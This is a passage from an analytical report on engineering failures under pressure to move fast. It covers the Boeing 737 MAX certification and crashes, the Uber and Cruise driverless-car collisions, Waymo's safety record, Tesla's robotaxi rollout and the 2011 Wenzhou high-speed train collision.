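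The four-second figure was poorly supported. The FAA later convened the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel that included specialists from NASA and foreign aviation regulators. In *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the panel reported that it had found no studies that backed the FAA's guidance on reaction times. Boeing's simulator sessions had also been easier than a real failure, in which a bad angle-of-attack sensor sets off a stall warning and false speed and altitude readings, as well as MCAS. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, found that Boeing had never tested how these together would affect a crew.

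Boeing should have revisited these questions after the March 2016 redesign, because a stabilizer that moves four times as far leaves much less room for error if a pilot reacts slowly. In December 2018, after the first crash, Boeing acknowledged to the FAA that it had not redone its failure analyses when it changed the software. It had also never analyzed what would happen if one sensor stopped working and the other then gave false readings. It had judged this combination extremely improbable, even though it considered a slow reaction to it "potentially catastrophic".

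In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016 a test pilot reported that MCAS was working against his attempts to trim the plane, and an engineer asked what would happen if the sensor data were wrong. A colleague answered, wrongly, that MCAS would shut down immediately. Another acknowledged that a pilot struggling against MCAS might gradually end up with the stabilizer badly out of position, but did not think this was a safety issue. Participants in a meeting that month decided that the software needed no redesign to deal with false readings and no additional flight tests. Teal told the committee that when he approved the March redesign, he did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could act repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond.

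The MAX meets the definition of under-testing, although the case is not clear-cut and some of the blame belongs to rules that allowed a regulator to find nothing wrong. The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, and a draft FAA review after the first crash found gaps in what Boeing had provided but no violation of the rules. However, the NTSB pointed out that federal rules require manufacturers to consider what warnings a crew would receive and whether it could detect the fault. Boeing's own requirements stated that MCAS must not interfere with recovery from a dive. Engineers are also supposed to return to the hazard analysis when they change the software, and Boeing did not do this for a large change to MCAS, which moved the tail.

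### What the FAA delegated and did not know

Under delegated certification, a regulator lets a manufacturer's staff approve parts of a design. The FAA has done this for decades because the manufacturer's engineers know the design best and the agency could not easily hire enough specialists to check everything. At Boeing, the employees who do this work are called authorized representatives. They are supposed to act for the FAA, but Boeing pays their salaries. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans.

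The FAA had at first kept the authority to approve two important safety analyses covering MCAS. In December 2016 it accepted one and delegated the approval to Boeing. The following month it rejected the other because some information needed correcting, but let Boeing approve the corrected version. It certified the airplane two months later. The panel also found that the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the MAX (Insurance Journal, 2019).

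In 2016 Boeing surveyed its authorized representatives. Of those who answered, 39 percent said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about what would happen if they reported it. The survey does not show that anyone pressured them about MCAS in particular. But at least four representatives knew about the ten-second reaction, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

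Boeing employees also had a reason to avoid drawing attention to MCAS. At a meeting in 2013, they worried that presenting it as a new function could have a "greater certification and training impact". They decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to speed trim, an existing feature of the 737, and an authorized representative agreed. In 2016, a few hours after the managers had approved the redesign, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. He said it operated only far outside normal conditions. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether Forkner did.

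Boeing denies that it hid MCAS from the FAA. In a letter to the committee in September 2020, it said its employees had repeatedly disclosed the system by name and described it as new. It also said that it had told regulators many times about the system's extension to low speeds, and that FAA staff had watched the expanded version during flight tests.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review supports part of this defense. It found that the FAA was "not completely unaware of MCAS", but that Boeing had disclosed the information in fragments to separate groups of officials. Boeing also had not updated its certification plans to describe the expanded system. As a result, the people who had to approve MCAS could not see how it worked as a whole. The panel believed that if the FAA's technical staff had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have required a separate review, which would probably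 have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the elevators.

Boeing's silence about another fault is much harder to defend. In August 2017, Boeing told its supplier that a cockpit alert, meant to warn pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, did not work on most of the MAX fleet. It planned to fix the alert in 2020 and did not tell the FAA or the airlines about the fault until after the first crash. Safety regulations did not require the alert, but it was part of the design the FAA had approved, and Boeing's manual for Lion Air's pilots still described how it worked.

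### Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines

In October 2018 a mechanic in Indonesia fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. On the plane's next flight the sensor gave a false reading and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, recognized the problem and told the crew to cut power to the stabilizer. They landed safely, but the captain's maintenance entry did not mention that they had needed to cut the power.

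The next day, October 29, the same plane took off from Jakarta as flight 610. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times as the pilots tried to raise it. Thirteen minutes after takeoff, the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

In early November, Boeing and the FAA sent pilots instructions that did not mention MCAS by name. Boeing described the system to airlines on November 10, after some had asked about it. In December the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could have 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, killing more than 2,900 people. It allowed the planes to keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and said it did not have the data to justify grounding them.

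If the fleet flew for 30 years, 15 crashes would average one every two years, so letting the planes fly during a repair lasting several months might have seemed an acceptable risk. The next crash came three months after the estimate, on March 10, 2019. A sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 began giving false readings soon after takeoff from Addis Ababa. MCAS activated four times and the plane crashed within six minutes, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the MAX on March 13, after regulators in China, Europe and Canada had already done so.

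### How much competition explains

Poor maintenance contributed to the Lion Air crash. The mechanic supplied photographs of his repair that showed a different airplane, and the FAA later revoked the certificate of the Florida company that had rebuilt the sensor. These lapses help explain why the sensor failed, but one failed sensor should not bring down an airliner. The Ethiopian plane had no known technical problems before its last flight, although a whistleblower accused the airline of faulty repairs and false records.

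Better-prepared pilots might have saved either plane, as the earlier Lion Air flight suggests, but that crew needed help from a third pilot. The two pilots of flight 610 had more than 5,100 and 4,200 hours on 737s. The Ethiopian captain had over 5,500 hours, though he had reportedly not trained on the airline's MAX simulator, and his first officer had only 207. Training is not a fully separate explanation, because Boeing had worked to minimize simulator training and had removed MCAS from the manual.

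Weak oversight was a problem before the MAX. In 2013 regulators grounded Boeing's 787 after two battery incidents. The NTSB found inadequate FAA supervision, mistaken safety assumptions by Boeing, and serious deficiencies that Boeing's authorized representatives had missed. These weaknesses did not come from the race with Airbus, but they made it more likely that a mistake on the MAX would get through certification.

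The evidence of concealment became stronger after the committee finished its work. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of conspiracy to defraud the United States, and admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. The deceived officials were responsible for pilot training, so the admission is connected to the promise Boeing had made to its customers. A jury acquitted Forkner, the only person prosecuted, in March 2022.

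Fear of losing orders clearly led Boeing to keep the old airframe, and the promise of cheap training gave it a reason to play down MCAS. There is much less evidence that competition caused engineers to skip the failure analysis in 2016. The notes from that June's meeting record technical reasons, chiefly that other systems would react to a bad sensor and that the effect of MCAS would be small by comparison. The engineers may simply have been wrong, but they were working on a program in which finding that pilots needed more training could have cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

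By January 2020 the crashes had cost Boeing nearly $19 billion, more than 40 times the largest penalty it could have owed Southwest. A company that understood the danger would have paid for the training, even if it cared only about money. The owners of the American reactors that Hausman studied lost income as soon as a fault stopped the plant. But Boeing sold airplanes successfully until the first crash, so its managers had little financial reason to look for a fault they did not believe existed.

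### Reforms and the position in 2026

Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares both sensors and no longer activates repeatedly, and in January 2020 it recommended simulator training for MAX pilots. The FAA allowed the plane to return to service that November. Senate Commerce Committee staff concluded that during the retesting, Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots would react to an MCAS failure. The earlier assumption about pilots' reaction time had proved wrong.

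In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an airplane's flight path without a command from the pilots, including how that system can fail. It also gives the FAA a say in who serve as authorized representatives and penalizes managers who interfere with their work. Two months later, Peter DeFazio, chairman of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2021), was still pressing the FAA to implement the law "without delay".

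The criminal case ended without a conviction. In 2024 the Justice Department said Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement, and a judge rejected the guilty plea the two sides then negotiated. The department agreed in 2025 not to prosecute, and the judge dismissed the case that November over the objections of victims' families.

The Department of Transportation's inspector general made 14 recommendations in a 2021 audit, and the FAA accepted them all. In June 2026 the inspector general still listed two as open. One calls for the Aircraft Evaluation Group, the part of the FAA that let Boeing take MCAS out of the manual, to document its approvals formally. The other calls for an update to the Changed Product Rule, which governs how far a new version of an old airplane must meet current standards. Boeing had used the exceptions in that rule to avoid fitting the MAX with a modern crew-alerting system,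 which ranks warnings for pilots when several go off at once.

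## Driverless cars: Uber, Cruise, Waymo and Tesla

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor support their optimism about driverless cars by comparing four American companies. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, has a reputation for releasing its cars cautiously. Cruise, majority-owned by General Motors (GM), expanded more aggressively and had worse safety results. Critics often accuse Tesla of using its customers as testers, and Uber's self-driving unit had a "notoriously lax safety culture". Waymo now leads the market, while Cruise and Uber's unit no longer exist. Narayanan and Kapoor think the market rewarded Waymo for its caution and punished Cruise and Uber for their carelessness.

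Investigators published detailed accounts of the crashes that damaged Uber and Cruise, so it is possible to check how the punishment came about.

### Uber: the Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what happened from the car's records.

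| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected the woman by radar and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Reclassified her, using laser sensors, as an unknown object that was not moving |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, first stationary and then traveling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her |
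| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle directly ahead, too late to steer around, and began a one-second delay before braking |
| 0.2 | Ended the delay, sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently |

The operator took the wheel a fiftieth of a second before the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

The software had detected her in plenty of time. It predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal based on its type. It normally expected a vehicle, for instance, to continue along its lane. But whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. It kept reclassifying the woman as she walked steadily across the road, and each time it treated her as a new object with no history. The designers had also not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

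Uber's engineers added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard, or the operator time to take over, but the software did not alert her when the delay began. If hard braking could no longer prevent the collision, the software did not brake hard, even though doing so would have made the impact less severe.

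Volvo's emergency braking could have provided independent protection, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated its system's response to 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming its sensors worked perfectly. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. After the crash, engineers changed the frequencies of Uber's radars and worked out which system should have priority. When Uber resumed testing nine months later, both systems were running.

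This left the operator as the only real safeguard. The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was her distraction by her phone, and that she would likely have had time to react if she had been watching the road. She had spent about a third of the drive looking down. Uber had made such distraction easier to miss in the autumn of 2017, when it cut the number of people in each car from two to one. It explained that a new tablet had simplified the second person's job and that the change let it run more cars. Managers seldom checked the cameras that faced the operators, although the checks they did make in under a year caught 18 people breaking the phone policy.

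Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, but repetition was no substitute for a hazard analysis. Operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and Uber's training course used motorized dummies to prepare them for this. The company therefore knew about the hazard, yet it put software on public roads that could not handle jaywalkers properly. It had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was safety.

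It is harder to show that competition was responsible. The NTSB attributed Uber's failures to an inadequate safety culture and also criticized Arizona's weak oversight of testing, but neither finding shows that Uber feared falling behind its rivals. Competition could have influenced the decision to use one operator, which traded some safety for a larger test fleet.

### Cruise: the October 2023 collision

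On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing against the signal, threw her into the next lane and drove away. A Cruise car with nobody inside then hit her at about 18.6 miles per hour. It stopped for a fraction of a second, then moved forward and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise (2024) filed two investigations of the episode with a California regulator, one by the engineering firm Exponent and one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably not have avoided the first impact either. But an attentive human would have known that the car had hit something and would have checked before driving on.

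Cruise's software responded differently to different types of collision. It was supposed to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact with a person. It rated side impacts as less severe and responded to them by pulling over to the edge of the road. Just before the collision, the woman lay almost entirely out of view of the laser sensors that the software used to locate an impact. They could detect only her raised leg, and the software wrongly placed her at the side of the car. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but a labeling error in its map prevented the software from accepting it as a place to stop.

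Luu, who published detailed notes on the lawyers' report, adds that the car could have continued for up to 100 feet. It stopped sooner because one wheel was spinning against the woman's leg, and the software treated the difference in wheel speeds as a fault, which limited her injuries by accident. Pulling out of traffic is reasonable after a scrape, but it is dangerous if the software may be wrong about where the victim is. A hazard analysis should have identified this danger. Cruise recalled 950 cars the following month to correct the software.

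By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. That day the company briefed the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issued its permits, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. It planned to play a 45-second video and let the officials ask questions. The employee playing it had a bad internet connection, so the officials may not have seen the dragging, and nobody from Cruise mentioned it. NHTSA received a copy of the video within hours, but the DMV had to wait ten days. Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. Luu notes that when safety and engineering staff asked whether to ground the fleet, the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer said no.

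On October 24 the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a human driver. The DMV had learned of the dragging from another government agency. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists among the legal grounds that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

Quinn Emanuel's lawyers, working for Cruise and GM, reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but not the regulators. They blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but found no proof of intent to mislead. Their strongest evidence against intent was that Cruise had given one regulator the complete video on the day it supposedly hid it from another. But two senior employees were relieved that the DMV had not noticed the dragging. The lawyers' verdict now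 looks generous, because in November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

The messages in the lawyers' report show intense pressure from news coverage rather than from Waymo. "We are under siege," one executive wrote on the night of the crash, referring to headlines that blamed Cruise for a collision a human driver had caused. Cruise's leaders were so determined to correct that story that they neglected the rest of what had happened. The lawyers were not asked to assess whether the cars were safe, so their report does not establish whether Cruise had put them on the road too soon.

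Other evidence suggests that Cruise had been in a hurry. In November 2022 it was about to expand to Phoenix and Austin and aimed for $1 billion in revenue by 2025, according to Axios' *Cruise, Waymo push robotaxis amid doubts about self-driving tech* (2022). It later announced plans for a dozen more markets, and Understanding AI's *Kyle Vogt exits Cruise, leaving Waymo as the clear robotaxi leader* suggests that pressure to meet these goals may have contributed to its mistakes. Craig Glidden, who became Cruise's president after the crash, acknowledged in The Star's *The very slow restart of GM's Cruise driverless car business* (2024) that Cruise "was really moving fast and other competitors were not". In a press report that *Slashdot Summary* reproduces, company insiders said Vogt had put speed ahead of safety because he wanted to dominate Waymo the way Uber dominated its smaller rival Lyft.

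This is better evidence of competitive pressure than anything in the Uber case, though much of it comes from people with a reason to blame a departed boss. It also describes ambition to win more than fear of losing. Cruise hurried when its main rival was moving slowly, whereas Boeing hurried because Airbus was taking its customers.

After the suspension, Cruise stopped its driverless cars across the country, and GM replaced nearly all of Cruise's management and laid off almost a quarter of its nearly 4,000 employees (Fortune, 2024). By comparison, Cruise faced a fine of at most $1.5 million in California for the alleged cover-up, and offered to pay $75,000 (Fortune, 2024). In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing the time and money needed to expand and an increasingly competitive market.

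### Waymo: a staged release

Parker, Guerrero and Melendez (2025) recall in *How GM's Cruise robotaxi bet derailed, turned into industry cautionary tale* that Cruise and Waymo cars both stalled in San Francisco intersections and blocked emergency vehicles in 2023. Waymo had these problems despite its caution, though it had taken longer to reach that point.

Waymo opened a driverless service near Phoenix in 2020 and began driverless operation in San Francisco in late 2022. California first let it carry passengers there with nobody behind the wheel, and required a separate permit to charge them. In 2023 Waymo was gradually expanding in Los Angeles while human drivers supervised its tests in Austin (Axios, *How self-driving cars can gain the public's trust*, 2023). Its first million miles with no human driver included two collisions of the kind people normally report to the police, according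 to Waymo (2023). By the end of June 2026 the total had reached 271.3 million miles. Waymo drove most of those miles after the early ones had gone well, which is how a staged rollout is supposed to work.

Waymo compares its crashes over those miles with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
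|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA, regardless of who was at fault. For human drivers, it uses police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the same counties, excluding freeways. It then gives more weight to the neighborhoods where its cars drive most, because crowded streets have more crashes. Researchers can download the data and repeat the calculation, and Waymo's staff have published the method in peer-reviewed journals.

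The comparison is open to several objections. Police never hear about some injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human figure on the assumption that they miss 32 percent of them. Without that adjustment, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 percent, rather than 82. Waymo makes no such adjustment for serious injuries, where its advantage is greatest, but that 95 percent reduction is based on small numbers, about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance could have inflated the estimate, but the true reduction is unlikely to be below about 85 percent.

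The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars, so the figures do not show that Waymo drives better than a sober person in a new car. Waymo lacks the data to correct for the time of day. It also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, such as when another driver swerves to avoid it and hits a tree. Hawkins reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. Even so, only a very large hidden error could erase a gap this size. Waymo's cars have been much safer than the human driving they replaced, at least on the streets where they operate.

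### How many miles are enough

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so they take far more driving to measure. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, worked out how much. American drivers had 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles. The calculation is the one used for reactor shutdown software, with miles in place of demands. To be 95 percent confident that a car does no worse than rate *r*, the miles needed without a death are:

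*n* = −ln(0.05) / *r* ≈ 3.0 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million

Driverless cars would have to travel about 275 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover it. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test driving alone before releasing them, and would need other kinds of evidence.

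At the end of June 2026, Waymo was 3.7 million miles short of the 275 million miles. It had earlier reported driving more than 4 million miles a week, so it should have passed the mark within days. But the 275 million figure applies only if nobody dies, and Waymo's public comparison does not separate deaths from serious injuries. At least one person has died in a crash involving one of its driverless cars. In that crash, in San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding human driver hit stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo. The national rate counts deaths regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to include this one. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

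The comparison with the national rate also calls for caution because that rate includes rural highways, where Waymo has done little driving, and because the 271 million miles come from many versions of the software. If Waymo restarted the count after each change, as engineers do for reactor software, it might never accumulate enough miles. Combining the miles from all versions is defensible only if updates rarely make the cars more dangerous.

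Kalra and Paddock also calculated that a company would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to estimate its death rate to within 20 percent, which would take about 42 years at 4 million miles a week. The serious-injury figures are therefore the best evidence available for now. Waymo could not have collected them before putting its cars on public roads, which suggests that engineers cannot always test a technology fully before it is used.

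### School buses and the San Francisco power cut

Waymo's crash figures do not capture every kind of failure. In the autumn of 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo's cars had illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times since the start of the school year. Some of these incidents came after Waymo had updated its software to prevent them. The cars hit no children, so the incidents did not raise the injury rate, but drivers must stop for school buses because children may run out from behind them. In December Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars.

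A fleet can fail all at once, as Waymo's did in San Francisco the same month. On December 20 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers and turned off traffic signals across much of the city. Waymo's cars stopped in intersections and added to the traffic jams, and the company suspended its service. Waymo later explained that its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes sends a request to a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many of them requested confirmation at the same time that the requests piled up and the cars waited in the road.

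Waymo had introduced the confirmation step as a precaution when its fleet was small, and it probably worked well when a single signal failed. Hundreds of millions of miles of driving do not test a fleet for a citywide blackout, because the usual statistics assume that each car's problems are independent. Cars that share software and a remote support center can all hesitate at dark signals at the same time, whereas a hesitant human driver delays only one intersection. The risk of such simultaneous delays may matter more than the crash rate when transport is treated as critical infrastructure.

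### Tesla: few published details

Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the front passenger seat to monitor each car. In January 2026 it began offering some rides with no monitor inside. Unlike Waymo, it relies mainly on cameras and builds on driver-assistance software that its customers already use under their own supervision. Tesla can therefore collect data from far more cars than its rivals. But miles driven with a human ready to correct the software are weak evidence of how it performs without one, as Uber's 50,000 trips along one route suggest.

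Tesla, like Waymo, must report robotaxi crashes to NHTSA, but in the first months of the service it asked the agency to withhold its crash descriptions as confidential business information. Outsiders could count the crashes but could not tell whether a Tesla had caused one or had just been waiting at a light. Tesla also did not publish a comparison like Waymo's, with downloadable mileage for each city and a separate count for unsupervised cars. Without that mileage, outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate for the driverless cars. This secrecy is a poor basis for calling the service either safe or dangerous.

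Permit rules have differed between states. Texas did not require a special permit when Tesla started there, although a law signed that month created one. California did require permits. As of June 2026, Tesla had not applied for one that had been granted for robotaxis made by Lucid, according to a headline on the car-news site that published Levin's *The Self-Driving Car Wars Have Never Looked More Stacked Against Cruise*. NHTSA can order recalls in every state. In October 2025 it opened an investigation into reports that cars using Tesla's driver-assistance software had run red lights and broken other traffic laws.

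### Did the market reward safety?

The order of events favors Narayanan and Kapoor, since serious harm preceded commercial decline at both Uber and Cruise. Uber stopped testing the day after the Tempe crash, Arizona suspended its permission a week later, and the company gave up its self-driving unit in 2020. Cruise lost its permits 22 days after the San Francisco collision and its funding 14 months after that. Waymo avoided a comparable disaster and took the lead.

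But the market had not penalized either company for the practices that led to the harm. Before October 2023, Cruise's aggressive schedule looked like a strength, and Parker and colleagues recall that for a moment it seemed the company might win. The victims in Tempe and San Francisco were pedestrians, so they could not have protected themselves by choosing a safer service. Officials had to impose discipline, and in Cruise's case that depended on the DMV being able to withdraw a permit at once and on another agency telling it about the dragging. Narayanan and Kapoor credit regulation and its "ever-present threat of license revocation" with only a small role, but in Cruise's case regulation seems to have been decisive.

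Four companies are also too few to separate the effects of safety from the effects of money. Alphabet could afford to let Waymo spend years on small trials, and a poorer company with the same attitude might have run out of cash first. Argo AI, another developer, closed in 2022 because Ford and Volkswagen no longer wanted to pay for it, not because of a crash. Including it would weaken the correlation.

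Tesla fits the pattern least well. When Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay, Tesla faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny but was also the world's most valuable carmaker. They wrote that it was not yet clear how much its attitude to safety would hurt the company. If Tesla's driverless cars turn out to be as safe as Waymo's, the company will have shown that a faster release can work. If they are less safe, the penalty will depend on whether regulators can see the details Tesla has kept from the public and whether the states where it operates are willing to stop it.

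## The Wenzhou train collision of 2011: haste without market competition

On the evening of July 23, 2011, a Chinese high-speed train ran into the back of another near the city of Wenzhou, killing 40 people. Lightning had damaged signalling equipment that should have stopped the train behind when the equipment failed. The equipment had gone into service before anyone finished testing it. Unlike Boeing, which had hurried because of Airbus, China's Ministry of Railways had no competing railway. It built the lines, ran the trains, and wrote and enforced the safety rules.

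### How signals keep trains apart

A fast train takes so long to stop that its driver cannot rely on seeing another train in time. Railways therefore divide the track into sections and normally allow only one train into each. In every section, a weak electric current runs through the rails to a receiver. When a train enters, its wheels and axles connect the two rails and divert the current away from the receiver, so the section shows as occupied.

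This arrangement, called a track circuit, also handles faults well. If a rail breaks or the power fails, the receiver again gets nothing, so the section shows as occupied even if it is empty, and the signal behind it turns red. Engineers call a design fail-safe if its faults lead to a safe state, which on a railway usually means a red light.

On the Wenzhou line, the track circuits reported to station computers called train control centers. These set the signals and sent codes through the rails to each train, where an automatic protection system could apply the brakes. Dispatchers in Shanghai saw on a screen which sections had trains in them. For the system to be fail-safe, a computer that lost contact with a track circuit had to treat that section as occupied.

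According to *A Hybrid Human and Organisational Analysis Method for Railway Accidents*, by Li, Tang and colleagues, the train control center had to meet the highest of the four safety integrity levels. That level allows fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours, a rate too low to demonstrate by testing, so most of the confidence in the center's safety had to come from its design.

Faults in fail-safe equipment leave trains stranded at red lights, so railways let drivers continue very slowly while watching the track ahead.

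### The evening of July 23

Severe lightning struck the area between 7:27 and 7:34 p.m. and damaged the signalling. Part of the track began to show as occupied with no train on it, which was a safe fault. But a fuse also blew in the LKD2-T1 equipment at Wenzhou South station. This appears to have knocked out train detection, according to Railway Gazette's account of the official investigation, and one signal showed green when it should have been red. A station technician noticed three faulty signals but missed that one.

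Two late trains were heading for Wenzhou. The first, D3115, reached Yongjia station at 7:51. The dispatcher knew about the faulty signals and told its driver to proceed by sight, below 20 kilometers per hour, if he met a red light. After D3115 left Yongjia, its automatic protection stopped it in the damaged section. The driver tried to switch to the mode that would let him continue by sight, but for more than seven minutes he could not get the train moving. He called the dispatcher six times and the station operator called him three times, but none of the calls connected.

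The track where D3115 stood appeared empty on the dispatcher's screen. The dispatcher let the second train, D301, leave Yongjia as normal and did not tell its driver about the faulty section. D301's automatic protection did not stop the train because the damaged equipment gave no sign of another train ahead.

At about 8:29 D3115 finally moved forward into a section with a working track circuit and reappeared on the screen. The dispatchers saw the danger and tried to radio D301, but less than a minute later it hit D3115 at 99 kilometers per hour. Several carriages fell from a viaduct. The official count was 40 dead and 172 injured. *Has the Wenzhou Train Crash Derailed China's High-Speed Railway Plan?* (Yang and Cao, 2012) puts the economic losses at more than $30 million.

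Several people missed chances to prevent the collision in the nearly one hour after the lightning. The station operator knew that D3115 had failed three times to change modes but did not tell the dispatcher. Maintenance workers left the damaged equipment in use and overlooked an alarm from a failed circuit board. The investigators criticized staff in Shanghai and Wenzhou for not warning D301's driver in time.

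The dispatcher worked 12-hour shifts and was handling at least ten trains in a storm with up to 50 lightning strikes a minute. Between sending off D3115 and D301, he received and dispatched eight other trains. Li and colleagues think he trusted the equipment to be fail-safe, which seems reasonable, since automatic signalling exists partly so that nobody has to remember where every train is. The rules also gave both the dispatcher and the station operator authority over D3115 in the damaged section, which made it easier for each to leave the problem to the other.

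When the equipment stopped collecting data properly, it showed controllers and maintenance staff very little about what had gone wrong, according to Cai and Wu (2013) in *A Realtime Train Safety and Collision Prevention System*. They also point out that the railway had no further defense against a collision if its automatic protection lost accurate information. Cai and Wu were proposing their own satellite-based warning system, so they had an interest in finding this gap, but the crash suggests they were right. One faulty installation at Wenzhou gave wrong information to the signal, the dispatcher's screen and the train's automatic protection, and the railway had no such backup as Sizewell B's second protection system, which contained no software.

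### How the equipment entered service

The State Council, China's cabinet, set up an investigation the day after the crash and published the results in December. Five days after the crash, Railway Gazette reported that the designer, the Beijing National Railway Research & Design Institute of Signal & Communication, had apologized.

The institute belonged to China Railway Signal & Communication Corporation (CRSC), a state-owned company that was also responsible for integrating the line's signalling. According to Han's (2012) summary of the investigators' report, the institute never organized a formal team to develop the LKD2-T1 and did not test it comprehensively. CRSC did not supervise the work properly, and the ministry allowed the equipment to be used at Wenzhou South before it had been tested enough.

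Li and colleagues add that the ministry's technical reviews had no sound basis. The ministry's Shanghai Railway Bureau, which operated the line, broke safety management standards by using the equipment before engineers had fully validated it. This makes Wenzhou a clearer case of under-testing than the 737 MAX, where much of the dispute is about whether anyone broke a rule.

The missing tests concerned how the equipment behaved when part of it failed. Cai and Wu, drawing on the official report, say that the software did not go to a safe state in abnormal conditions and that the design documents were poor and did not match the finished product. They believe that full testing, including of error conditions, would have exposed the defects. For example, a tester could have simulated a train on the track, removed the fuse and checked whether the section still showed as occupied. The flaw had no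 effect until something broke, so years of ordinary running might never reveal it.

A proper hazard analysis should have covered what would happen if the fuse blew. In a 2012 MIT thesis, *Application of CAST and STPA to railroad safety in China*, Dong found that nobody had systematically analyzed the hazards of either the railway as a whole or the design of its equipment. Dong also found no clear policy on what to do when safety and performance conflicted.

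The ministry was in a hurry. In 2010 China spent more than 700 billion yuan, or about $109 billion, on high-speed rail. Li and colleagues, who used the official report, government documents and interviews with Chinese railway experts, conclude that the ministry rushed construction and development to "catch up or be ahead of the schedule" and paid too little attention to safety. They list time pressure among the causes but do not identify an opening date that led anyone to skip a particular test. The official report seems to have been more tentative, since Railway Gazette says only that it discusses whether rapid construction may have contributed to the faults.

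The government was investigating its own ministry, which is a reason to read that report carefully. The government held 54 people responsible and named three men as mainly to blame, according to Beijing Review (2011): the former railway minister Liu Zhijun, the former deputy chief engineer Zhang Shuguang, and CRSC's former chairman, Ma Cheng. Liu and Zhang had been under investigation for misconduct before the crash, so the government risked little by blaming them. The report also came out more than a month after the legal deadline (Associated Press, 2011). Still, a government trying to protect itself would have had little reason to invent the finding that its own ministry had installed unfinished equipment.

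Officials had already damaged public trust by how they handled the wreckage, which crews began burying near the track soon after the crash. China Daily's *Wenzhou train crash 'due to design failures'* (2011) gives the investigators' explanation that local officials had followed past practice and had stopped before burying any vital evidence. The report did not reveal whether similar faults had turned up on other lines.

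### What changed afterwards

In August 2011 the government suspended approvals of new high-speed lines and cut speeds from 350 to 300 kilometers per hour on some routes and from 250 to 200 on others. Lower speeds give drivers and dispatchers more time to react, but they do not correct a false green light, and D301 was traveling at only 99 kilometers per hour when it crashed. That month the state-owned manufacturer China CNR also recalled 54 bullet trains because faults in the trains, not in the signalling that failed at Wenzhou, had caused delays.

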